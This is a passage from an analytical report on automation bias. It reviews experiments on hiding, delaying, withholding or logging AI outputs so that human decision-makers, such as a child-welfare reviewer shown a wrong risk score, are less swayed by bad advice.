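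Rickard, a clinician, nevertheless began to predict the model's outputs. SickKids' *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care* reports that the proportion of these children she sent for invasive nuclear scans fell from 80% to 58% over three years. The research team called this effect induced belief revision. SickKids explains that it can arise when a clinician develops an unconscious intuition by collecting and labelling the data, or learns to anticipate a model after repeatedly seeing its inputs and outputs.

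The hospital considers the change beneficial because fewer children had an invasive test. The change is weak evidence of the model's influence, because it concerns one clinician and there is no comparison with colleagues who never encountered the model or its data. Three more years of experience, new guidelines or a different mix of patients could also have reduced the number of scans. Rickard may have been able to predict the model's outputs because both had learned from similar patients.

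If repeated exposure has this effect, an instruction to disregard one output would leave most of the effect in place. A reviewer who has seen thousands of scores may have learned that the software rates families with earlier referrals as high-risk. She could ignore the score of 85 completely and still rate the family as the software usually would.

Such learning could also have affected the Dane County trial, because the same commissioners decided cases with and without the assessment. After a year of seeing assessments, they may have been able to guess the recommendation when it was hidden. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) assume that assessments in earlier cases did not influence later decisions. To make this more plausible, they use only each person's first arrest in the study and cite evidence consistent with the assumption. Even with that restriction, commissioners could still learn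 from other people's scores. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the trial to examine how the way scored cases are allocated among judges can bias the estimated effect. If commissioners did apply what they had learned to the hidden cases, the 5.6-point figure understates the tool's influence, and experienced users of a system make a poor comparison group even when its output is hidden.

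## Experiments on withholding, delaying or removing the output

An office that doubts whether its staff can disregard a bad AI output can change whether and when they see outputs. It can hide outputs, show them only when someone asks or seems to need help, require staff to record their own judgment first, or remove outputs after staff have seen them. Researchers have tested all of these arrangements, though seldom with outputs that participants knew were wrong. Most must be in place before a bad output appears, so they could have protected the child welfare reviewer from the score of 85 but do much less for her once she has read it.

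An arrangement that weakens the influence of wrong outputs usually weakens the influence of correct ones too. Its overall effect therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong:

Change in accuracy = (share of outputs that are wrong × accuracy gained on those cases) − (share that are right × accuracy lost on those cases)

Suppose hiding the advice makes people 20 percentage points more accurate when the AI is wrong and 5 points less accurate when it is right. Hiding it then raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a fifth of the time.

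### Hiding part of the output

Fingerprint software searches a database for prints that resemble one from a crime scene and returns a ranked list of candidates. In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Itiel Dror and colleagues put 3,680 such lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners, who made 55,200 comparisons. The researchers varied where the matching print appeared on the list. Its position affected how often examiners missed it, and they wrongly identified prints more often near the top of the list, even when the matching print was further down.

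A laboratory can prevent this by hiding the match scores and shuffling the candidates. Examiners keep the main benefit of the search, which has reduced a huge database to about 15 prints, but they have to judge each print without knowing how the software ranked it. The main drawback is that finding a match takes longer. If the true match is usually first on the ranked list, an examiner usually finds it on the first comparison, but with a shuffled list of 15 she needs eight on average. Examiners also lose some information, because the ranking could have helped them choose between two very similar prints.

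A system can also hide its recommendation and show only that a decision deserves care. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues report testing this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries in *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* (INSEAD Knowledge). At critical moments, the players were shown the best move in some games and only a signal that the position was critical in others. In the rest, they got no help.

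Players who saw the best move did better on that move, but on later moves they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. One participant admitted to trusting the recommendations "without calculating". The attention signal helped less with the immediate move but also improved later ones. Strong players got more than 70% of the immediate benefit from the signal alone, while weaker players got less.

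The recommendations in this experiment were highly accurate, so the results show what people lose when a system withholds good advice. They don't show how an attention signal compares with a bad recommendation. A false alarm should usually do less damage, because it wastes some of a player's thinking time but doesn't suggest a wrong move.

In child welfare, an attention signal would be harder to keep neutral. A reviewer who reads "look closely at this family" will probably assume that the software found something alarming, whereas "this position is critical" does not favour any particular move. To prevent that assumption, the software would have to send the same signal for unusually low scores as for unusually high ones.

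### Advice on request

In August 2025 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, compared advice that people could ask for with advice they could not avoid. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) covers 3,793 adults in the United Kingdom and the United States, who answered questions designed to provoke well-known biases. One group had no AI. Another could click to chat with an AI assistant. A third had to send the assistant at least one message before answering each question. (A fourth group used an assistant that asked reflective questions instead of giving answers.)

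For each question, the researchers changed one detail that should not have mattered and measured how much it changed people's answers. In the anchoring question, participants compared the number of babies born in the United States each day with either 100 or 50,000, a figure they knew was random, and then estimated the number of births. The other questions concerned a meeting room already paid for, a taxi route that had gone well or badly on one trip, and a magazine subscription with or without an inferior "decoy" option. Some of the figures below are calculated from BIT's regression results.

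| What the irrelevant detail changed | No AI | AI behind a click | AI required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of daily births | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Share keeping the paid-for room | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points |
| Share choosing the slower-on-average taxi route | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points |
| Share choosing the cheap subscription | 10 points | 18 points | 30 points |

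The assistant helped people with the first three questions but made the decoy effect worse. It could correctly explain the effect and then recommend the option the decoy was meant to promote. On all four questions, people who had to click to reach the AI had results between those of the other two groups. Requiring the click seems to have reduced the AI's influence whether its advice was good or bad.

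However, people who had to use the assistant were more likely to drop out. The completion rate was 94% without AI, 83% with the optional assistant and 70% with the required one. If those who dropped out would have answered differently from those who stayed, the groups are no longer comparable. BIT calculates that under worst-case assumptions, some of the effects could shrink a lot or reverse.

The births question also shows that an AI system can help someone resist an irrelevant number. The system gave people a well-informed estimate to use instead, so they did not have to work out how much the 50,000 had influenced them. Similarly, running the software again on the right family's file would give the reviewer a new score that could replace the 85 in her thinking. Nobody would then know what she would have decided unaided, but that matters little if the new score is accurate.

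Showing an AI's answer only on request relies on people to know when they need help. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, had 80 people decide whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. An AI system that was 92.5% accurate gave its answer either automatically or when the person pressed a key. When they could choose, people asked for the answer on only 27% of the pairs.

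Overall accuracy was about the same whether people had to ask for the AI's answer or saw it automatically. When the AI was right, people did slightly worse if they had to ask. When it was wrong, they did somewhat better, but that difference could be due to chance. People also followed the AI more often when they had asked for its answer, probably because they asked when they were unsure. A reviewer who requests a score for a confusing file would also be unsure, and would have little basis for disputing a score of 85.

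### Advice when the system expects it to help

The system could instead show its advice only when people need it. A simple rule would be to hide uncertain outputs. In an interview published by MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, a researcher describes a study of people reading chest X-rays with AI help. When the AI's output was uncertain, people who could see it were less accurate than those who could not. They treated it as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they were reading. A rule based on certainty would not have stopped the reviewer's score, though, because software can produce a very confident score from the wrong file.

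Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested showing people an algorithm's risk score only when a second algorithm expected the score to be more accurate than the person. Their 1,096 online participants each predicted how likely 50 defendants were to break the conditions of their release before trial. Participants first made each prediction unaided. The second algorithm, which had learned from 6,250 earlier human predictions, then used the participant's prediction, the risk score and the defendant's details to determine whether to display the score.

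The table compares this rule with four others. The accuracy score is 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect prediction scores 1. The last two columns give the share of harmless defendants whom participants rated high risk and the share of violators whom they rated low risk.

| When participants saw the risk score | Accuracy score | Harmless but rated high | Violator but rated low |
|---|---|---|---|
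| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| At random | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| When the algorithm expected it to help | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Whenever it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

The learned rule displayed the score for 37% of predictions and led to more accurate predictions than always displaying it, but the improvement was small. About a third of the defendants violated their conditions, so rating every one of them at 30% would also have scored about 0.78. The learned rule also made people miss more violators, 51% compared with 42%. An office worried about overlooking a child in danger might find that increase unacceptable.

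The last row shows how much better a perfect rule could do, but using that rule requires knowing how each case turned out. The learned rule was right about whether to show the score 74% of the time. It would probably fail on a score from the wrong family's file if it relied on the same mixed-up records.

Advice also has more influence when it is shown less often. The average weight of advice was about 0.8 under the three selective rules and 0.32 when the score always appeared. Among people who saw the score at random times, those who happened to see it less often gave it more weight. Noti and Chen suggest that people come to treat constant advice as routine and value advice more when it is scarce. If so, reviewers may find a bad score harder to disregard when a selective rule shows it than when they see hundreds of scores every week.

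### Judging before seeing the output

Forensic scientists have a formal version of judge-first order, called linear sequential unmasking. It addresses a problem that became notorious in 2004, when the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings after a computer search produced him as a candidate. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that once examiners had noticed real similarities between the prints, they began to see details in the blurred print that they had picked up from Mayfield's clear one.

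Under linear sequential unmasking, the examiner works in a fixed order:

1. She examines the print from the crime scene without seeing any suspect's print.
2. She records the features she finds and how confident she is in each.
3. She then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
4. She may revise her first analysis only within set limits, and has to record what she changed.

With this approach, the reviewer would read the file, enter a rating with her reasons, and only then open the score. She would read the teacher's note about a tired child before knowing that the score was 85. The score could still influence her final rating, but her initial rating and reasons would be on record.

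*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, was an influential early test of this idea with AI advice. The 199 participants chose ingredient substitutions to make meals healthier. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it and some had to wait for it. Together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than showing them the suggestion with an explanation did. But people disliked the most effective designs most. As Kokje and colleagues point out, the published results combine the designs, so it is hard to say how much deciding first contributed.

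#### Student teachers and misleading advice

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested the effect of order alone. Student teachers at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a rationale for each. An answer counted as correct only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. Half the AI recommendations agreed with the panel, and half contained a plausible mistake. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed her work. The misleading recommendation was to call on students at random, on the assumption that her silence showed a lack of engagement.

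After exclusions, 72 participants had judged before seeing the AI's advice and 76 had seen the advice first. When the advice was misleading, those who judged first were correct 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. They also copied the AI's wrong plan and rationale less often, in 26% of cases compared with 47%. A third group worked without AI, and its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of participants who judged first and then saw misleading advice.

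When the AI's recommendations were correct, accuracy was almost the same whether people judged first (65.2%) or saw the AI first (66.2%). On these figures, judging first raises accuracy by 16 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by one point when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy unless the AI is right more than about 94% of the time. The one-point loss is uncertain and could be as large as 12 points. With a loss that large, judging first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 57% of the time.

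The two procedures also differed in other ways. Yan later asked the people who saw the AI first to reread the scenario, while those who judged first went straight from the recommendation to their final answer. Yan did not publicly register the analysis beforehand, and the same panel approved both the answers and the recommendations. But a difference of 16 points is large, and it remained when Yan included the people excluded by the cleaning rules.

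Even when people judged first, in 10% of the misleading cases they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's output.

#### Advice only when the AI disagrees

In the last experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 86 participants first decided whether two faces matched, then saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They could then change their answers. In another part of the experiment, the same participants saw the AI's answer together with the faces.

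| Pairs of faces | First answer, before any advice | Final answer, with advice only on disagreement | Advice shown with the faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 89% | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 74% | 62% | 72% |
| All pairs | 88% | 93% | 92% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two ways of showing advice. When people judged before seeing the advice, they did better if the AI was right but worse if it was wrong, although the design should reduce errors when the AI is wrong.

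Kokje and colleagues attribute this to the 26% of wrong-advice cases in which the person's first answer already matched the AI's, so no contradiction appeared. When they leave these cases out, judging first looks better. But that comparison is unfair, because it removes people's own mistakes only from the group that judged first. Their first answers were right on 74% of these pairs, slightly more often than the answers of people who saw the wrong advice immediately. After they saw the advice, accuracy fell to 62%, entirely because some people who had been right changed their minds.

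Of the people who correctly disagreed with a wrong AI, 84% kept their answer. Switching was reasonable, since the AI was right in 64% of all disagreements and people had no way to check its answers. The experiment used only nine pairs of faces on which the AI was wrong, so the 10-point gap may depend on those particular faces.

Yan's recommendations came with professional-sounding reasons, while the face-matching AI displayed a single word. Reasons can change how people interpret a scenario, and people who have already formed their own reading may be better protected against that. A label such as "match" gives them less cause to reinterpret what they saw. If this is the explanation, asking people to judge before they see the output should help most when the output is a machine-written summary or a score with reasons.

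#### A rating to return to

A person who records a judgment before seeing the AI output can return to it if someone later flags the output. Suppose the reviewer had entered 40 before opening the score and 52 afterwards. When her colleague phoned about the mix-up, she could have restored the 40 without having to forget the 85 or estimate how far it had moved her. No other arrangement in these experiments allows this. It works only if she makes the first rating before she sees the score, since asking her for an "independent" rating after the phone call would not recover her original judgment.

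Even a first rating may not be fully independent if the reviewer uses the software every day. Noti and Chen found that people who saw the algorithm's score after every prediction almost stopped predicting zero risk, a prediction the algorithm never made. People who never saw the scores predicted zero 10.5% of the time, and were more accurate than usual when they did. Under the learned rule, participants still predicted zero 11% of the time. People who always saw the score had begun to imitate it before it appeared, like the clinician in Toronto who learned to anticipate a model.

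### Taking the output away

When an output stays on the screen, the instruction to ignore it is the only measure against its influence. Kokje and colleagues cite a 2018 face-matching study by Fysh and Bindemann in which people used the AI's judgments in their decisions even though they were told to ignore them. This is unusually close to a literal instruction to disregard AI output. But as Kokje and colleagues describe it, the instruction covered the AI's judgments in general, not just judgments found to be wrong, so participants may have used them because they thought they were useful.

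People may already have learned from an AI's output by the time it is removed. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) used the same tissue-sample task as Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments on warnings. The simulated AI mislabelled every sample of one kind. After a number of samples, the researchers switched it off and participants continued alone. The table shows how often participants got samples of that kind wrong in the two experiments that had this second phase.

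| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI on, then off | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI at any point | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI on, then off | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI on | 7% | 37% |

In Experiment 2, the AI raised the error rate by 29 percentage points while it was on, and the rate was still 13 points higher after the AI was switched off. Switching it off removed a little over half of its influence. In Experiment 3, switching it off removed only about an eighth of its influence, if the 7% is the baseline, even though 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations.

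Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People who had been following the labels may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a wrong rule from the AI. The researchers also showed people new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, so neither answer was correct. In both experiments, people who had used the AI tended to give these samples the same label the AI had given the ones it got wrong. This fits a learned rule better than inattention, though a person who isn't looking closely might also repeat the AI's usual answer.

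Switching the AI off barely reduced accuracy on the other samples, because people made hardly any mistakes when they judged them without it. In a harder task, switching it off would also deprive people of its good advice. In the chess experiment, players did worse on the moves after a recommendation. In BIT's trial, the assistant's benefits did not clearly last. Participants who answered two new questions without it showed about as much bias as people who had never used it.

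The last row of the table covers a weak form of judge-first order, in which participants classified 40 samples alone before the AI was turned on. They still copied its mistakes as often as people who had used it from the start. Practice without AI is evidently not enough to protect people. They probably have to commit to their own answer on each case before seeing the AI's.

These participants moved on to new samples once the AI output stopped, so none of them had to disregard an output they had already seen for the same case. For the reviewer, the result matters most if the software has a systematic fault, because she could pick up the same error as a habit over months of use, but not from a single mix-up between two surnames.

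It is unclear how long such habits last. Yan retested the student teachers about two weeks later, without AI. The group that had seen the AI's output before judging answered 41% of new scenarios correctly, compared with 47% for the group that had judged first and 45% for the group that had never used AI. The differences could easily be due to chance.

### Handing the case to a fresh reviewer

If a reviewer saw a bad output before recording a rating, the office can give the file to someone who has not seen the output. Courts do the same when a judge decides that an instruction cannot undo the harm, declares a mistrial and has a new jury hear the case.

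Replacing a reviewer who is trying to disregard the output (D2) with one who never saw it (D0) removes the residual influence on average. But reviewers also differ for other reasons, so a new rating of 48 or 30 in a single case would not show how much the score had influenced the first reviewer.

None of the experiments in this section reassigned a case, so the argument relies on the D0 groups in other experiments. It is strong when little of the first reviewer's work reaches the second, but in an office much of it might. For example, the first reviewer may have written "signs of neglect at school" in her notes after reading the teacher's comment with the 85 on her screen. A colleague who reads the notes sees no AI output, but the score can still affect her rating through those words. To prevent this, the office would have to give the colleague the original records without the notes, the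 first rating or the reason for the transfer. From a reason such as "the software got this one wrong", she could infer that the score was probably extreme.

The new reviewer would lack any useful information the first had gathered, for example from a call to the school. She would also need to read the whole file, so routine reassignment would take a lot of staff time. The jury research suggests reserving reassignment for files with little or ambiguous evidence, where a discredited score is likely to have the most influence, and for cases where an error would do serious harm.

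## Experiments on recording reliance and holding people accountable

An office could leave AI outputs on the screen and record what staff do with them, or tell staff they will have to answer for their decisions. Both measures cost less than a second reviewer, and both rely on people taking more care when someone may check their work. But in the experiment closest to testing a record, doctors followed some wrong AI results more often when they believed the AI results would stay on file.

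### AI results kept on file

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, each image was labeled "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly by an AI program. The researchers had chosen these labels themselves and made 12 of them wrong, calling eight patients without cancer abnormal and four with cancer normal.

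In one session the radiologists were told that the AI's results would be saved, and in another that they would be deleted. In the last session they were again told that the results would be saved, and a box marked the suspicious area on every image labelled abnormal. The labels were the same in all three AI sessions. The table covers only the 12 images with wrong labels.

| Session | Unneeded scan recommended | Cancer missed |
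|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result kept | 86.0% | 33.0% |
| AI result deleted | 80.5% | 26.7% |
| AI result kept, with boxes | 80.5% | 20.7% |

If the "kept" session serves as D1 and the "deleted" session as D2, the promise to delete the results reduced the AI's influence on unneeded scans by about 16%, to 29 percentage points, and its influence on missed cancers by about 21%, to 24 percentage points. Nobody had told the radiologists to disregard the AI or told them which labels were wrong, so these figures show how keeping a record affects ordinary reliance.

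Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when its result is on file. A radiologist who wrongly overrules a recorded "Abnormal" has left evidence against herself. The same worry would make her more likely to follow correct results, so deleting the record could also reduce accuracy somewhat.

The evidence for this is thin. The difference in unneeded scans was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but that in missed cancers was not (p = 0.13). The analysis covered five radiologists, who made only 40 decisions per session on the images wrongly labelled abnormal, so the significant difference of 5.5 points amounts to about two decisions. All the radiologists were authors of the paper, although the researchers hid the study's purpose from them until the end. The researchers excluded a sixth radiologist for doubting the cover story and not noticing the instructions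 about saving.

The session without AI always came first, so any change in how the radiologists read X-rays over the following months would look like AI influence. The comparison between keeping and deleting is less affected by order, because three of the five radiologists did the "kept" session first and two did the "deleted" session first. The session with boxes always came last, which makes its low rate of missed cancers hard to interpret. The radiologists also knew that no patient could sue them over a research image. If fear of blame caused the difference between the "kept" and "deleted" sessions, that difference could be larger in a hospital.

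The radiologists in this experiment believed that the file would contain the AI's result, but they could not record their own first impression. A doctor who had written "normal, no follow-up" before seeing the AI's label could point to that entry later, which might make disagreeing with it feel less risky.

### Accountability for the decision

Accountability goes further than a record, because someone expects the decision-maker to explain or justify what she did. Much of the early research used simulated flights. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes one such task, in which students kept an aircraft on target while watching four gauges and a map, and an automated aid announced events and told them which button to press. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. They still followed the aid an average of 3.92 of the six times its recommendation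 contradicted the other instruments.

They did this even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that its directions were correct 82% of the time when the actual figure was 94%. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Over all 100 events, though, students with the aid responded correctly to more of them, an average of 88.7 compared with 83.7.

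Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested accountability in an experiment published in 2000. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) summarises their finding that people who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions checked the automation more and showed less automation bias. This is encouraging for the reviewer, since anyone who reads the file can often find out whether a score makes sense. But the participants in these simulations had instruments that could show at a glance whether the automation was right, and a family's file rarely makes it that easy to check a score.

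The results for professionals were less clear. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights with similar opportunities for error. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did perform differently from those who didn't, but the researchers made this comparison after the fact. It can't show that feeling accountable made pilots more careful, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

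In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable. With about 13 students for each combination of aid and accountability, this is only weak evidence that accountability can prevent the errors a bad aid causes. Wilkins also says it is unclear whether older findings on accountability, most of them about people dealing with other people, apply to modern automation.

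#### A hiring dashboard

Kupfer and colleagues tested accountability with software closer to the reviewer's. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, picked the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that scored the applicants. The researchers planted three errors per job. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement, and it underrated a third because it failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

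A control group learned how the dashboard worked. Another group also read a general warning that similar systems had made errors, with advice to check all the relevant information. A third group read instead that European data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the selection, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

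The warning led to somewhat more checking. In the first task, the warned group opened an average of 15 detailed pages about the applicants, compared with 8 in the control group. In the second, they spent 32 seconds reading the applicants' interviews with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds. Four of the 18 checking measures differed significantly between the groups, but the warned group did not choose significantly better applicants.

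The message about responsibility did not significantly change participants' checking or choices, although that group reported feeling more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues point out that people in an experiment already expect to be evaluated, so an extra reminder may add little. The task was also easy. Every group got more than four of the five choices right on average, which left little room for improvement. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Because every group had the dashboard, the experiment can't show how much the scores influenced anyone.

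#### Accountable to whom, and for what

Studies disagree about whether people should be accountable for how they decide or for the outcome. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier work in which decisions improved when people were accountable for how they decided, but not when they were accountable for the outcome. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, however, researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Those accountable for accuracy made more accurate forecasts than those accountable for how they reasoned, and the gap grew over time. Accountability for the process did more to spread useful knowledge among forecasters.

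The difference may depend on whether people find out how their decisions turned out. Forecasters eventually learn the answers to their questions. But if the reviewer gives a family a low rating and nobody reports them again, she may never learn whether the children were safe. An office that judged her by outcomes would mostly hear about the families she had rated too low, which would give her good reason to rate everyone higher. Holding her accountable for her process suits her work better, but it requires a record of what she looked at and when.

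People may also choose the answer they expect their audience to prefer. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that accountability often leads to more effort and better decisions, but that anticipating a third party's preferences can make decisions worse. This would explain why the flight simulations and the radiology experiment had different results. In the simulations, an accountable student could defend her decision by pointing to the gauges. A radiologist with an ambiguous X-ray had no such proof, and agreeing with the recorded AI result was the easiest decision to defend.

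A flag could reverse that incentive. Once the file shows that the 85 came from another family's records, a rating close to 85 becomes harder to defend than one far from it. If the record includes the flag, the reviewer might therefore find it easier to resist the score, or she might even overcorrect so that nobody can accuse her of using it. Bernstein and colleagues did not test this, because their radiologists never learned which labels were wrong.

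### Asking people how much they relied on the AI

The easiest way to record reliance is to ask at the end of the form, "Did the AI influence your decision?", but people's answers are a poor substitute for observing what they did. The students in the phone-book experiment often denied being influenced, although the averages showed an influence. In an experiment by Hood (2023), participants reported relying more on an AI agent when it explained its advice more fully, but they did not actually rely on it more. The warned participants in Kupfer's study rated their own decisions at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 3.7 in the control group, although their choices were not significantly better. They may have been rating their effort.

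People who are accurately aware of an influence may still be swayed by it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 American investors ranked three real but anonymised pharmaceutical companies, discussed them with a chatbot, and ranked them again. The chatbot argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance. For half the participants, it also tied its arguments to their age, job, income and values.

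In the group with personal arguments, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others. This group also moved further towards the chatbot's ranking and reported more influence (5.2 compared with 4.5 on a seven-point scale). The two groups' opinions of the chatbot's quality, correctness and trustworthiness did not differ detectably, so an office that monitored only how much staff trusted the software would have missed the change.

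Self-reports were more accurate than usual here, because the group that moved further also reported more influence. But these are averages, so they do not show how accurately any one person reported her own movement. Participants who noticed the influence also may not have tried to resist it. Nobody had asked them to disregard the chatbot, the researchers had chosen companies that people could sensibly put in any order, and someone who recognised that a good argument had changed her mind had no reason to change it back.

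In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) compared students' reports of relying on ChatGPT with their behaviour on each task. The 342 students at a Chinese university answered 24 reasoning questions, and two of the three groups could consult ChatGPT after giving a first answer. Among students who simply consulted it, the correlation between how much they said they had relied on it and whether their final answer matched its recommendation was only 0.24, which leaves about 94% of the variation in the reports unexplained.

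The third group also had to answer three questions before finalising each answer: what their own reason was, which part of ChatGPT's explanation was based on evidence, and what would make them reject its recommendation. In this group the correlation rose to 0.51, and students accepted 40% of wrong recommendations instead of 62%. If this result is correct, a short written exercise produced a large improvement.

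However, Ren's published figures are inconsistent. Students who consulted ChatGPT without the three questions reportedly matched its recommendation on 59% of all tasks and on 62% of the tasks it got wrong. ChatGPT was right on 66% of tasks. If these figures were correct, the students could have got at most about 51% of the tasks right, but their reported accuracy is 72%. At least one of the figures must be wrong. The correlations are also in doubt because they depend on the same measure of matching.

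The measure would have another weakness even if the numbers were consistent. It counts a student as having relied on the AI if she chose B, consulted ChatGPT, saw B and kept her answer, yet she may have been accurate when she said that it had not influenced her. A record can distinguish agreement with an output from reliance on it only if it includes the student's first answer.

### What a useful log contains

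A reliance log needs six entries. In the example below, the reviewer rates the family before opening the score, following the judge-first order described earlier.

| Entry | Example | Why the office needs it |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment | 40, at 14:02 | Gives a starting point that the score on the screen could not have moved |
| Time of exposure | Opened the score at 14:05 | Confirms that the first judgment really came first |
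| Output | 85, with the reasons displayed | Preserves what she saw, even if the software later changes the score |
| Flag | "Wrong family", at 14:15 | Separates ordinary reliance from influence after a correction |
| Final decision | 52, at 14:25 | Shows how far she moved |
| Reason | "Two missed clinic appointments" | Lets a colleague check the reason against the file |

From these entries, anyone can calculate that the reviewer moved 12 of the 45 points between her first rating and the score, a weight of about 0.27. The score came from another family's file, so the right weight was zero. The log doesn't prove that the score caused the whole movement, because she may have noticed the missed appointments on a second reading, but the office can use it to identify which case to look at again.

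The times matter as much as the numbers, because if the flag arrived after the final decision, she had no chance to use it and the office should reopen the case. The software should record the times and the output automatically, since people filling in a form at the end of the day could easily get the order wrong.

The stated reason is the weakest entry. If the score led her to look for signs of danger, she will sincerely give the missed appointments as her reason, and they did happen. A colleague can check that they are in the file, but not whether she would have given them the same weight without seeing the score of 85. A menu of ready-made reasons would also make it easy for people to click whichever is most convenient, as with the hospital alerts.

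None of these experiments compared people who kept such a log with people who did not, so they provide no evidence that logging by itself reduces anchoring. A log can be used to measure influence and to find cases that need another look. Any protection for the first judgment comes from making it before the output appears.

#### Two offices with the same agreement rate

Many organisations record only the AI's output and the final decision, which can hide large differences in reliance. Suppose two offices each decide 100 yes-or-no cases, and people never change a first judgment that matches the AI's answer.

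| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment matched the AI | 88 | 60 |
| First judgment differed from the AI | 12 | 40 |
| Switched to the AI's answer | 2 (17%) | 30 (75%) |
| Final decision matched the AI | 90 | 90 |

People in Office A mostly reached the same answer as the software independently, and when they disagreed with it, they usually kept their own view. People in Office B deferred to it in three out of four disagreements. A manager who sees only the last row would miss this difference and conclude that the two offices rely on the software equally.

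Neither pattern is bad in itself. If the software is much more accurate than the staff, Office B may be making better decisions than Office A, which may be ignoring good advice. To find out, the managers would need to know how the disputed cases turned out, or have experienced colleagues judge them without seeing either answer. But if someone has flagged outputs as worthless, a high switching rate after the flag is a warning sign however accurate the software usually is.

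### Cases with the output hidden

The switching rate still doesn't measure the AI's influence. When only two answers are possible, anyone who changes an answer that differs from the AI's ends up agreeing with it, so some of Office B's 30 switches would have happened even if the AI's answer had not been shown.

The office can estimate how many of these switches would have happened anyway by hiding the output in a random sample of cases. The software still calculates its answer but doesn't display it. Staff make a first judgment, wait or reread the file for as long as they normally would, and make a second one. Suppose that staff changed their judgment in 20% of the cases where it first differed from the hidden answer. About 8 of the 40 disagreements in Office B would then have become agreements without the software, so the software accounts for roughly 22 of the 30 switches.

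Hidden cases can also reveal an influence that does not appear in a list of switches. An output that matches a person's first judgment may stop her from reconsidering it. Suppose that, without seeing the output, staff would change their minds in 6 of the 60 cases where their first judgment matched the AI's answer, and would switch to the AI's answer in 8 of the others. They would then agree with the AI in 60 − 6 + 8 = 62 cases, compared with 90 when the output is displayed. The output therefore raises agreement by 28 cases in every 100, including six in which nobody appeared to change their mind. If the software was wrong in some of those six, seeing its output kept people from correcting their own mistakes.

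The sample has to be random. If staff chose which outputs to hide, they would probably choose easy cases, where people rarely change their minds. The sample also has to be fairly large. Among 100 hidden cases, Office B would have about 40 initial disagreements, and an estimate of 20% from those 40 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

The software can display the hidden output as soon as the second judgment is on record, so hiding it need not deprive any family of useful advice. The person may then revise her decision, but the office measures influence from only the first two judgments. The Dane County trial withheld the assessment entirely in about half the cases.

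Researchers can sometimes measure influence without hidden cases. Rahman and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, but they assigned the chatbot's ranking independently of each participant's own. Participants who changed their minds for unrelated reasons would, on average, have moved no closer to the chatbot's ranking, so the average movement towards it measures the chatbot's influence. A child welfare office can't use this method on real families because it would have to show staff random scores.

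Hidden cases measure how much the software influences people in general. Measuring the influence that remains after an output is flagged requires flagged cases too, and those should be rare if the software works well. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that companies deliberately put errors into such systems and point out any that people miss. On training files, an office could do this safely and run the full three-group test with its own staff and software.

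### Having to explain only a rejection

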